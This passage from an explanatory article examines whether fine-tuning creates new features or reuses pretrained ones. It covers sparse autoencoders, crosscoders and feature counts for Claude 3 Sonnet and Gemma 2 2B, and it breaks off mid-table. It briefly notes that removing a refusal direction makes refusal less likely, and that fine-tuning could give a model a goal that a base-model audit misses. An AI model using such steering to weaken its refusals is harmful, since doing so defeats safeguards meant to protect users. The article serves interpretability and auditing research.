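# Does fine-tuning create new features or reuse existing ones? The evidence from comparing models before and after training

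## Features, fine-tuning and the comparison of two models

Developers first pretrain a large language model by training a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus of books, web pages, code and conversations. The result is a base model. They then fine-tune it by training the same network further, usually with far less computation and on a much narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning can turn a base model into a chat model, which answers as an assistant. It can also add a skill or change the model's behavior in ways nobody intended. Researchers compare the model's internals before and after fine-tuning to learn whether it created new features, which are properties the model represents internally, or changed how the model uses the features from pretraining.

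The usual answer, the reuse claim, is that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses its existing features and creates few new ones. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue for a version of this claim in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic. Their evidence is that features tend to represent similar concepts before and after fine-tuning. They caution that some representations in fine-tuned models do not come from pretraining, and that the reused ones may simply be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would mostly find reuse because that is mostly what their tools can detect.

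The stronger reachability claim is that fine-tuning can produce only goals built from features that formed in pretraining. If this is true, auditors could use a complete inventory of a base model's features to bound the goals that any fine-tuned version could acquire, so they would know in advance what to look for. Otherwise, fine-tuning could give a model a goal with no counterpart in the base model, which the inventory would miss. Counting features in a handful of fine-tuned models can support the reuse claim, but it does not establish what longer or different training could produce.

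### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the model holds a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and successive layers update it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. Its attention part brings in information from other tokens, and its MLP part (a small network that works on one token position at a time) transforms what is there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer ℓ computes

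h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the vector for the input token plus the sum of all earlier layers' outputs (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). To compare two models, researchers typically run the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model and record the residual stream at the same layer of each, often the middle one. Each token then yields a pair of vectors of equal length.

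The individual entries of such a vector are hard to interpret because single neurons often respond to several concepts with no visible connection, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations. On this view a feature is a direction, and the further the activation vector extends along it, the more strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues add that a feature should predict the presence of a concept, and that changing the feature should change the behaviour associated with that concept. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, every activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions. The weaker form, that some concepts correspond to directions, has much better support, since researchers have also found concepts that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting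 subspaces.

A layer with a few thousand dimensions has room for only a few thousand mutually perpendicular directions, yet models appear to represent far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents the extra concepts by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, illustrates the resulting interference with five feature directions in a plane, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose two neighbouring features, 72 degrees apart, are both present with strength 1. Projecting the vector onto the first direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the neighbour contributes cos 72° ≈ 0.31. If the second feature were instead 144 degrees away, the projection would be 0.19. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Adding dimensions quickly reduces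 the problem, because for any fixed limit on the overlap between directions, the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks but states that it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, but such neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

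If the hypothesis holds, fine-tuning could add another direction to a space of unchanged size, so anyone looking for new features could not detect the addition from the network's shape.

### Sparse autoencoders

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, it should be possible to recover those directions from a large sample of activations. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a learned dictionary. The dictionary has more latents than the vector has dimensions, commonly four to eight times as many for the middle layers.

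The encoder comes first. For each latent it takes a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector h and adds a constant. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero, which switches most latents off. What remains is the list of latent activations, z. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's own direction, its decoder vector, and adds up the results to give a reconstruction ĥ:

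z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

Here E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, b and c are constants, and the columns of D are the decoder vectors. Training adjusts all four to reduce the loss, averaged over a large corpus:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which encourages sparsity, and λ sets how much error to accept for a sparser description. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but small changes in the weights don't change the count, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Each decoder vector usually has a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking them all and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

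A small example shows the parts at work. Take an activation vector with two entries, h = (2.6, 0.8), and a dictionary of three latents, with all constants at zero:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Encoder result | After ReLU | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | 2.0 | 2.0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1.25) | 1.0 | 1.0 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.92 | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), which equals h exactly. If latent 1 responds to French text and latent 2 to polite requests, the dictionary represents this token as strongly French and moderately polite.

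Latent 1's encoder weights differ from its decoder vector because the encoder has to subtract what latent 2 contributes to the first entry. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore treat the encoder as a detector and the decoder vector as the feature's learned direction. Researchers comparing models do the same.

The penalty also makes training settle on activations that are too small, an effect known as shrinkage. In the same example, with a deliberately large λ of 0.8, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Lowering both activations by 0.25 changes the reconstruction to (2.2, 0.6), which adds a squared error of 0.2 but reduces the penalty to 2.0, so the total loss falls to 2.2. Newer designs avoid shrinkage by replacing the penalty with a hard limit on the number of activations. A Top-k SAE keeps the k largest activations for each input, and a Batch Top-k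 SAE keeps an average of k per input across a batch. The choice between a penalty and a hard limit turned out to affect how many features seem new after fine-tuning.

### Why a latent is only an estimate of a feature

The loss does not measure whether the latents match the features the model uses. The vector (2.6, 0.8) is also the sum of 2.6 × (1, 0) and 0.8 × (0, 1), so a dictionary with those two directions could also rebuild it exactly. A single latent pointing along h would need an activation of only 2.72, compared with a total of 3 for the original pair. If French text and polite requests nearly always occurred together in the sample, and in those proportions, one merged latent would give a lower loss than two separate ones, even if the model computed the two properties separately.

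Dictionary learning is known to recover the true directions under certain conditions, the main one being that the directions overlap little. Barez and colleagues think that large language models probably violate this condition. They also describe the errors seen in practice. In feature absorption, a latent that should activate on any word starting with S fails to activate on "short", because a latent specific to that word has absorbed part of its direction. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. For example, a latent for "bank" may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Some latents duplicate one another, and in a badly tuned SAE between 10 and 50 per cent almost never activate at all. The number of latents therefore doesn't indicate the number of features. Dictionaries are also incomplete, as Jørgensen and Hansen note,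 so the absence of a latent is weak evidence that the feature is absent.

The biggest problem in comparing models is chance. Two SAEs with the same design and training data but different random seeds often share fewer than half their latents. Frequent and clear-cut latents tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary a good deal. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same model could therefore produce a long list of "new" features that appear in the second but not the first. This is a good reason to fit one dictionary to both models together, as the crosscoder does, or to carry a single SAE over from one model to the other.

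### Cosine similarity, KL divergence and steering

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The decoder vectors of latents 1 and 2 above have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Researchers comparing models use cosine similarity to check whether a feature points the same way before and after fine-tuning.

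KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all outcomes of P × log(P/Q), and it is zero only when the two are identical. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) uses it to test whether latents matter for behaviour. The researchers add selected latents to the base model's activations, run the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measure how far the resulting next-token predictions diverge from the chat model's actual ones. A smaller divergence means that those latents account for more of the behavioural difference between the two models.

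Steering means adding a direction v to a model's activations h while it runs and watching how its output changes. The edited activations are h + αv, where α sets the strength. One common way to find v is to average the activations on prompts that a model refuses, average those on matched prompts that it answers, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding this direction makes refusal more likely, and removing it makes refusal less likely. With an SAE, researchers can instead hold one latent at a chosen value and pass the edited reconstruction to the later layers.

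A successful steering experiment is evidence that a direction influences behaviour, not just that it correlates with a concept. It does not reveal the mechanism, since the added vector may disturb several features at once, and a direction that works on one task may fail on another. How well SAE latents steer is disputed. On the benchmark AxBench (2025), they did worse than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen attribute much of that result to poor choice and labelling of latents. Using labels from human-tagged text, they brought SAE steering close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though still short of plain prompting. The selection of the latent may therefore explain a failed steering experiment as much as the model does.

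### Model diffing

Dumas and colleagues define model diffing as the study of the mechanistic changes that fine-tuning introduces. The name comes from software, where engineers review a new version of a program by reading the "diff", a list of the lines that changed. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. The hope was that auditors could check a new model for safety by focusing on how it differed from the last one deployed. Chris Olah, who led the team, pitched this as a safety strategy in a talk in Iceland in 2019. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, another researcher's account of his thinking, describes the aim as finding how models differ in their high-level concepts, and suggests tracking a single model the same way throughout its training.

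Researchers already had several measures of the overall similarity between two networks' representations, but these measures do not identify what changed. A diff in the Clarity team's sense needs units that a person can inspect one at a time, which is why researchers adopted the method once SAEs could provide many such units.

Researchers also had reasons to expect few differences between the two models. Fine-tuning uses much less computation than pretraining and aims at narrower changes, so Dumas and colleagues reasoned that its effects should be easier to understand than the whole model. Lindsey and colleagues pointed to earlier results suggesting that fine-tuned models use much the same mechanisms as their base models, or that fine-tuning hides abilities in ways that are easy to undo. SAEs trained on a base model had also worked largely unchanged on its fine-tuned versions. Marks and colleagues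 add that adapting a useful existing mechanism is probably an easier way to fit new training data than building another from nothing, much as evolution reshaped one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

All of this depends on fine-tuning changing a model only slightly, and developers have been fine-tuning more heavily. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger fine-tuning runs would leave models less similar to their base models. They also think the extent to which current fine-tuning merely draws out existing abilities is poorly understood.

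## What it would mean for a feature to be new

The number of new features fine-tuning creates depends on what counts as new, and researchers use the word for several different changes. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, they took features specific to one model as a sign of what fine-tuning had made the model learn or forget. But a feature can also seem new because the model has started using an old direction on new kinds of text, or because later layers have started responding to that direction. These changes require different measurements, and some of them are forms of reuse.

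### The parts of a feature that can change

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, give a formal account of how features change during further training. They developed it to explain why networks lose old skills while learning new ones, but the algebra fits fine-tuning equally well. For an input x, they write a layer's activation vector as

h(x) = f₁(x) φ₁ + f₂(x) φ₂ + … + fₙ(x) φₙ

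Here fᵢ(x) is a number measuring how strongly feature i is present in x. The feature vector φᵢ has a direction and a length, which together determine how the layer encodes the feature. Later layers recover it with a readout vector rᵢ, whose dot product with h(x) should come close to fᵢ(x). Fine-tuning can therefore change when a feature is active (f), how the layer encodes it (φ) or how later layers read it (r). At least seven changes could pass for a new feature:

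- The model starts using a direction that the base model did not use, which adds a term to the sum.
- An old direction becomes active on different inputs, so f changes but φ does not.
- An old concept moves to a different direction, so φ rotates.
- An old feature becomes stronger, either because φ gets longer or because f takes larger values on the same inputs.
- Two old features start being active together.
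- Later layers do something different with an old feature, so r changes.
- A combination of old features, such as "harmful request inside a story", gets a direction of its own.

Masip and colleagues model how features rotate, how their vectors change length, and how readouts stop matching their features. They assume a fixed list of features, known in advance, so they do not explain how a new feature is added. They define a feature as having vanished when the length of its vector falls to zero. By the same logic, a new feature would appear when its vector grows from zero, so the difference between a new feature and a strengthened one would be a matter of degree.

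Their measure of how cleanly a layer encodes a feature, its allocated capacity, shows why strength matters:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / [(φᵢ · φ₁)² + (φᵢ · φ₂)² + … + (φᵢ · φₙ)²]

Two features whose vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. If the first vector shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41 and the other's rises to 0.92. Fine-tuning could do the reverse and lengthen the vector of a feature that was too faint for later layers to read reliably. The model would then show a new behaviour without using a new direction.

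Rotation is harder to interpret. In a dictionary of a million latents, Lindsey and colleagues found that nearly all those shared by the two models had closely aligned decoder vectors, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate further. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) interpreted low similarity the same way, and found more of it in synthetic data when they rotated the shared features further.

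However, a feature can rotate without changing the model's output if the readout vectors rotate with it. Something similar seems to happen inside a single model, where Lindsey and colleagues found signs that MLP layers pass many features on unchanged but along a different axis. A changed direction is therefore weak evidence of a new feature unless the inputs that activate it, or its effects, have changed too.

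### Why "absent from the base model" cannot mean linearly independent

Defining a new feature as a direction that no combination of the base model's features can produce doesn't work, because no feature would qualify. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that researchers often use for these comparisons, has 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream. Any 2,304 linearly independent directions span that space, so every vector in it is a weighted sum of them. SAEs for this model commonly have 16,000 latents or more, and their decoder vectors almost certainly span the space. Every direction in the chat model is then a weighted sum of the base model's decoder vectors, whatever it represents. The same would be true of a dictionary of 2,304 random directions, so it isn't evidence that fine-tuning reused existing features.

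A more useful definition is that a direction is absent if no small set of base latents can closely approximate it. Suppose a base dictionary had 16,384 decoder vectors pointing in random directions. The vector nearest to a new random direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with it and account for less than 1 per cent of its squared length. Reconstructing the direction exactly could take 2,304 vectors. If one base latent instead had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the direction, it would account for 90 per cent of the squared length by itself, and few researchers would call the direction new. For cases between these extremes, researchers have to choose how many latents to allow and how much error to accept.

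This test is limited by the base dictionary, which may be incomplete. Comparing that dictionary with one from a second SAE trained on the chat model would not help, because separately trained SAEs differ even when they are trained on the same model.

A direction can be defined as absent from the base model if the model's activations hardly vary along it, which can be tested without a base dictionary. The total variance is the sum of the variances along any 2,304 perpendicular directions, so the average share per direction is 1/2,304, or about 0.04 per cent. A share far below that suggests that the base model makes almost no use of the direction. A larger share is only weak evidence that the base model represented the new concept, because features in superposition overlap. If an old feature has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the new direction, 9 per cent of the old feature's variance falls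 along the new direction, even if the base model never represented the new concept.

### One example under seven definitions

Suppose both models have a feature for "declining", which is active when the model is about to refuse. The numbers here are invented. Researchers give each model 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. In the base model, the feature is active after 20 of the harmful requests. In the chat model, it is active after 950, including the same 20. It is active after 10 of the harmless requests in each model. The feature has the same direction in both models, and its activation is 5 whenever it is active. Adding the direction at that strength makes either model refuse 80 per cent of the time.

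| What counts as new | Measurement that could settle it | Result for "declining" | New? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direction the base model did not use | Rebuild it from a few base latents; measure the base model's variance along it | One base latent is enough; variance on harmful requests is 0.49 | No |
| An old direction active on new inputs | Run the same prompts through both models and compare which ones activate it | 20 harmful requests before, 950 after | Yes |
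| An old concept in a different direction | Match the concept by its meaning, then take the cosine similarity of its two directions | 1 | No |
| A change of strength | Compare activations on inputs where both models use the feature | 5 before, 5 after | No |
| A change in which features are active together | Correlate "harmful request" with "declining" in each model | 0.04 before, 0.94 after | Yes |
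| A change in what later layers do with it | Add the direction at equal strength in each model and compare the outputs | 80 per cent refusals in both | No |
| A combination with its own direction | Look for a component that is present only when both ingredients are | None found | No |

A user would see a model that nearly always complied with harmful requests now refuse nearly all of them. A researcher counting directions would correctly report no new ones. Fine-tuning has added a computation that links two existing features, so earlier layers now activate the feature for declining whenever they detect a harmful request.

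Careless measurement could change the verdicts by making a feature that activates on more inputs look like one that activates more strongly. The declining feature's average activation over all 1,000 harmful requests rises nearly 48-fold, from 0.1 to 4.75, entirely because more requests activate it.

Whether a feature seems absent from the base model also depends on the text used to test it. On harmful requests, the variance of the declining feature in the base model is 25 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.49. If researchers instead used ordinary web text in which only one token in 10,000 follows a harmful request, and nothing else activates the feature, it would be active on two tokens in a million. Its variance would be about 0.00005, so it would seem absent. To show that a feature is absent, researchers therefore need text that would activate it if it were there.

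Lindsey and colleagues suggest a simple way to find old directions with new inputs by training an SAE on the base model, running it on both models' activations for the same prompt, and listing the latents that are active in only one of them. This works well for a feature like declining, but it cannot identify a new direction because the SAE has no latent for one. They suspect that a crosscoder works better when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total computation.

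### Why a crosscoder cannot separate new features from shifted ones

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. It computes one activation for each latent and multiplies it by two decoder vectors, one for the base model and one for the chat model. Researchers call a latent chat-only if its base decoder vector is close to zero. A natural interpretation is that the base model lacks the feature.

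The declining example shows what is wrong with that reading. After 930 of the harmful requests, only the chat model declines. If the latent for declining had equal decoder vectors for the two models, the crosscoder would wrongly add declining to its reconstruction of the base model on those requests. It can avoid this error by using a separate latent with no base decoder vector.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) consider the general case of a concept that has the same direction in both models but partly different inputs. They argue that an ideal crosscoder would learn a shared latent for inputs where both models use the concept, a chat-only latent for inputs where only the chat model does, and a base-only latent for inputs where only the base model does. Even an ideal crosscoder would therefore have a chat-only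 latent for declining, with a direction that the base model already uses.

A direction that fine-tuning created from nothing would also produce a chat-only latent. Minder and colleagues acknowledge as a significant limitation that their crosscoder cannot distinguish novel latents from existing ones whose activation patterns have shifted. They leave the problem open, though a later design, the tied crosscoder, lets one concept be active at different times in the two models.

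Their own data contain likely examples of shifted features. In a crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, they found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents were mainly active in different contexts, as expected if the models encode a concept identically but use it on different inputs. The latents in the remaining pairs overlapped more, so the crosscoder may have split one shared feature in two.

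By contrast, when a second crosscoder used a Batch Top-k limit instead of the penalty, none of its chat-only latents had a similarity above 0.9 with any latent that was shared or belonged mainly to the base model. This is evidence against most of those latents being old directions used on new inputs, but it doesn't rule it out, because a modest rotation would bring the similarity below 0.9, and the dictionary may have missed the older use. A more direct test would be to search for text on which the base model's activations extend along a chat-only latent's decoder vector. If such text exists and has the same meaning, the feature is old.

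### Three hard cases

Even with perfect measurements, researchers would disagree about whether some features are new. One example is a feature that detects a token the base model never saw in training. Chat models use special template tokens to mark where a user's message ends and the reply begins. Suppose one of these was absent from pretraining, and the chat model has a latent that activates on it. On pretraining text, the base model's activations might not vary at all along that latent's direction. But a model has an input vector for every token in its vocabulary, including tokens it was never trained on, so giving the base model this token would probably still move its activations in some distinctive direction.

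Checking what else activates the direction helps here. If it is also active in the base model at the end of a speaker's turn in an ordinary transcript, fine-tuning has attached an existing feature to a new input. If nothing in the base model corresponds to it, the direction is new, though it may represent only the presence of the token.

Minder and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the chat-only latents in the Batch Top-k crosscoder were active mainly on template tokens. When they replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's at template tokens alone, and then ran the chat model's later layers, the predictions came about as close to the chat model's as when they added the more chat-specific half of the latents they tested. Much of what distinguishes the chat model is evidently concentrated at these positions, so a latent active there may well represent something about the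 preceding request.

A chat model may not need a new direction to detect a conjunction of two old features. Suppose the base model has features for "harmful request" and "fiction", and the chat model treats a harmful request inside a story as a special case. If each feature contributes 1 when present, their sum is 0, 1 or 2, and a later layer can detect the conjunction by checking whether the sum exceeds 1.5. As one participant points out in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an online discussion of experiments on the open model LLaMA-2-13B, a model represents every such "and" without using extra capacity. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, would therefore find the conjunction in the base model as well, so the probe's success would not show whether the chat model has a separate direction for the conjunction.

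Comparing four kinds of input gives a better test:

h(both) − h(harmful only) − h(fiction only) + h(neither)

If the layer merely adds two feature vectors, the result is zero. A consistent non-zero vector means that the conjunction has its own component. Small components may arise by accident, since a model may compute one feature slightly differently when another is present. Participants in the same discussion suggested that this explains why probes can sometimes detect "exactly one of A and B" even when the combination seems useless. The evidence was mixed. One participant's probes were over 90 per cent accurate on the individual features but at most 75 per cent accurate on the combination, a score that a probe for "A or B" would also reach. Some suggested that activations should vary more along the directions of features the model relies on than along those of such by-products. A component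 much larger in the chat model than in the base model would be a sign that fine-tuning had created a new conjunction.

Such a conjunction is new if a new feature means a new direction, but the features it combines all existed before fine-tuning. A supporter of the reachability claim could therefore count it as built from pretrained features. The claim would then rule out very little, unless its supporters limit which combinations qualify.

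The remaining case is a direction that exists in the base model but has no effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction causally disconnected if it varies with a concept but no later component responds to it. If fine-tuning changes the later layers so that they do respond, the model gains a new behaviour even though the direction and the inputs that activate it stay the same. An SAE or crosscoder trained on the direction's layer would show no difference, because the activations there have not changed.

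Researchers could look for such a change by steering both models along the direction, but such interventions can mislead. Makelov and colleagues studied patching, which copies part of the activation from one input into the model's run on another. Besides disconnected directions, they define dormant ones, which could change the output but do not vary between the inputs. Suppose the activations for inputs A and B are (4, 0) and (0, 0), where the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. Patching from A into B along the diagonal changes B's activation to (2, 2). The output now changes because of the second coordinate, which was zero for both inputs. A researcher could easily but wrongly conclude that the model normally uses the diagonal to represent the difference between A and B.

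The effect can be large in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites Makelov and colleagues' experiments on indirect object identification, a task in which a model must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Patching a misleading direction in an MLP layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole layer gave −8 per cent on the same measure. Comparing the two results is a useful check, although some researchers argue that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream, where most model comparisons take place, is less prone to the problem.

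Researchers would have to send the same edited activations through the later layers of both models to detect a change in readout. Minder and colleagues added latents to the base model's activations but always ran the result through the chat model's later layers, so their experiment measures differences that exist by the layer where they intervene, but not changes in how later layers respond. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues see a similar gap in their own comparisons. They consider it an unsolved challenge to show that the features they extract reflect differences in how the models process information, and not just superficial differences in representation.

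## How crosscoders count features found in only one model

Despite these limits, much of the evidence for the reuse claim comes from counting crosscoder latents found in only one model. Lindsey and colleagues designed the crosscoder to track features across the layers of a single model, then trained one on two models.

### One activation and two decoder vectors

For each token, the crosscoder takes the activation vectors of both models at the same layer, h(base) and h(chat). Its encoder combines them into a single activation for each latent i:

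zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ(base) · h(base) + eᵢ(chat) · h(chat) + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ(base) and eᵢ(chat) are the latent's encoder weights for the two models, and bᵢ is a constant. The decoder multiplies this one activation by a different vector for each model:

ĥ(base) = z₁ d₁(base) + z₂ d₂(base) + … + c(base)

ĥ(chat) = z₁ d₁(chat) + z₂ d₂(chat) + … + c(chat)

A latent has the same activation on a given token for both models, so any difference between the models has to appear in its two decoder vectors. One vector may be close to zero, or the two may point in different directions. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a crosscoder identifies a feature by the inputs that activate it, while an earlier method for tracking features across layers identified it by its direction. A concept can therefore remain a single shared latent even if fine-tuning changes its direction.

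Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large sample of text:

loss = ‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(chat) − ĥ(chat)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖)

The first two terms are the squared reconstruction errors for the two models. The third is an L1 penalty that multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its two decoder vectors' lengths. Unlike an ordinary SAE, a crosscoder can't fix its decoder vectors at length 1, because their lengths show how much each model uses a latent. Because the penalty includes these lengths, halving an activation and doubling both decoder vectors doesn't lower the loss.

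Suppose h(base) = (2, 0) and h(chat) = (2, 1.5) at some token. Latent 1 has the decoder vector (1, 0) for both models and an activation of 2. Latent 2 has the decoder vectors (0, 0) for the base model and (0, 1) for the chat model, and an activation of 1.5. The base reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 0) = (2, 0), and the chat reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1) = (2, 1.5), so both are exact. The penalty before multiplication by λ is 2 × (1 + 1) + 1.5 × (0 + 1) = 5.5. Latent 2 is chat-only because it contributes nothing to the base reconstruction even when it is active.

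### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Apart from its penalty, a crosscoder is an ordinary SAE trained on the two models' activation vectors joined end to end. For Gemma 2 2B, the joined vector has 4,608 entries, half from each model. Minder and colleagues show that the two descriptions give the same reconstructions. An SAE on joined vectors would normally use the length of the joined decoder vector, √(‖d(base)‖² + ‖d(chat)‖²), in its penalty, while the crosscoder uses the sum of the two separate lengths, ‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖. According to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, the sum encourages latents that belong to one model, and using the joined length does not produce them.

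Part of the reason is that the joined length penalizes one shared latent less than two separate ones. A latent with decoder vectors of length 1 in both models has a penalty of 2 per unit of activation under the sum, but √2, or about 1.41, under the joined length. Two separate latents, one for each model, would have a total penalty of 2 under either rule. Combining them into one shared latent therefore reduces the penalty by about 29 per cent under the joined length and leaves it unchanged under the sum.

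The two penalties also treat short decoder vectors differently. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and a chat decoder vector of length 1. Whenever it is active, the base model's activations extend by 0.1 along the same direction, perhaps only because another feature overlaps with it. If λ is 0.4 and the chat vector stays fixed, training chooses the length a of the base decoder vector to minimise one of these:

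with the sum: (0.1 − a)² + 0.4 (1 + a)

with the joined length: (0.1 − a)² + 0.4 √(1 + a²)

The loss with the sum is smallest at a = 0, and the loss with the joined length is smallest at about a = 0.083. The sum adds 0.4 to the loss for each unit of base length, however short the vector is. The joined length adds almost nothing for a small move away from zero, so it puts little pressure on training to remove the base vector completely. In this example, the sum would remove any base contribution up to 0.2, including a real one, so some chat-only latents could be artefacts of the penalty.

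Lindsey and colleagues note that the joined length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, and suggest that it may be preferable when the aim is not to find latents specific to one model or layer. The sum was thus chosen to make model-only latents easier to find, and the number a crosscoder finds depends partly on that choice.

### Sorting latents by relative decoder norm

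Once training is finished, researchers compare the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. "Norm" is the mathematical term for length. Minder and colleagues define the relative decoder norm as

Δ = ½ × [ (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖) + 1 ]

It is 0 when the chat decoder vector has no length, 1 when the base decoder vector has none, and 0.5 when the two are equally long. Three invented latents show how it works:

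| Latent | Length of base decoder vector | Length of chat decoder vector | Δ | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Base-only |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.55 | Shared |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.98 | Chat-only |

Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if Δ is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. A chat-only latent can still have a base decoder vector nearly a fifth as long as its chat one. In a shared latent, the shorter vector is at least four-fifths as long as the longer one. A latent whose base vector is half as long as its chat vector has a Δ of 0.75 and belongs to none of the three groups.

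Other researchers use different cutoffs for model-only latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, for example, use 0.05 and 0.95. A difference in activation scale between the models also affects the result. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B has longer activation vectors than the base version, which moves the whole distribution towards the chat-only end.

Some evidence suggests that the measure can detect real differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated synthetic activations for two imaginary models, so they knew which features the models shared. The relative norms fell into three groups, as they do for real models, and the relative sizes of the two groups of features found in only one model followed the true proportions.

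Lindsey and colleagues also found three clear groups of latents within a single model when they used a crosscoder variant to compare the residual stream before an MLP layer with that layer's output. One latent present only in the output activated on words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its inputs were latents that each activated on particular words of this kind in particular contexts, so the layer had evidently computed the general concept from more specific ones. Similarly, a chat-only latent could represent something the chat model computes from features inherited from the base model.

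### The counts for Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B

In a paper published in October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. They trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer, and the relative norms of the decoder vectors formed three obvious groups. Each model had 4,000 to 5,000 latents of its own, or 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of the dictionary. Nearly all the rest had substantial decoder vectors in both models.

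That percentage leaves out the few thousand shared latents whose two decoder vectors had a very low or negative cosine similarity. There were about as many of these as there were latents exclusive to each model. Their number doesn't show whether they represent reused concepts or something new. The researchers called the whole comparison very preliminary and asked readers to treat it like results presented at a lab meeting.

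Outsiders could not check the result directly because Claude's weights are not public. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and released their code and crosscoder, which had 16,384 latents. They trained it on middle-layer activations from 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a public text collection, and half from a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

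The reconstructions explained about 78 per cent of the variance in each model's activations, meaning their squared error was about 22 per cent of the error from always guessing the average activation. On average, 81 latents were active per token. When the researchers replaced the real activations with the reconstructions, each model kept about 95 per cent of the predictive performance it would have lost with the layer set to zero. They considered these results good enough for research, with substantial room for improvement.

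The three groups appeared again, and most shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, though a few had low or negative similarity. There were about 225 chat-only latents (1.4 per cent of the dictionary) but only about 60 base-only latents (0.4 per cent), whereas the numbers for Claude were nearly equal. Kissane and colleagues did not know why, but suggested that the imbalance could be a property of Gemma 2 2B or a result of how they had trained the crosscoder.

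Minder and colleagues later counted the latents in the same crosscoder and trained a larger one, with the same type of penalty, on the same layer of the same two models. Their figures show how much such percentages can vary:

| Crosscoder | Latents | Base-only | Chat-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Lindsey and colleagues) | 1,000,000 | 4,000–5,000 (0.4–0.5%) | 4,000–5,000 (0.4–0.5%) |
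| Gemma 2 2B (Kissane and colleagues) | 16,384 | about 60 (0.4%) | about 225 (1.4%) |
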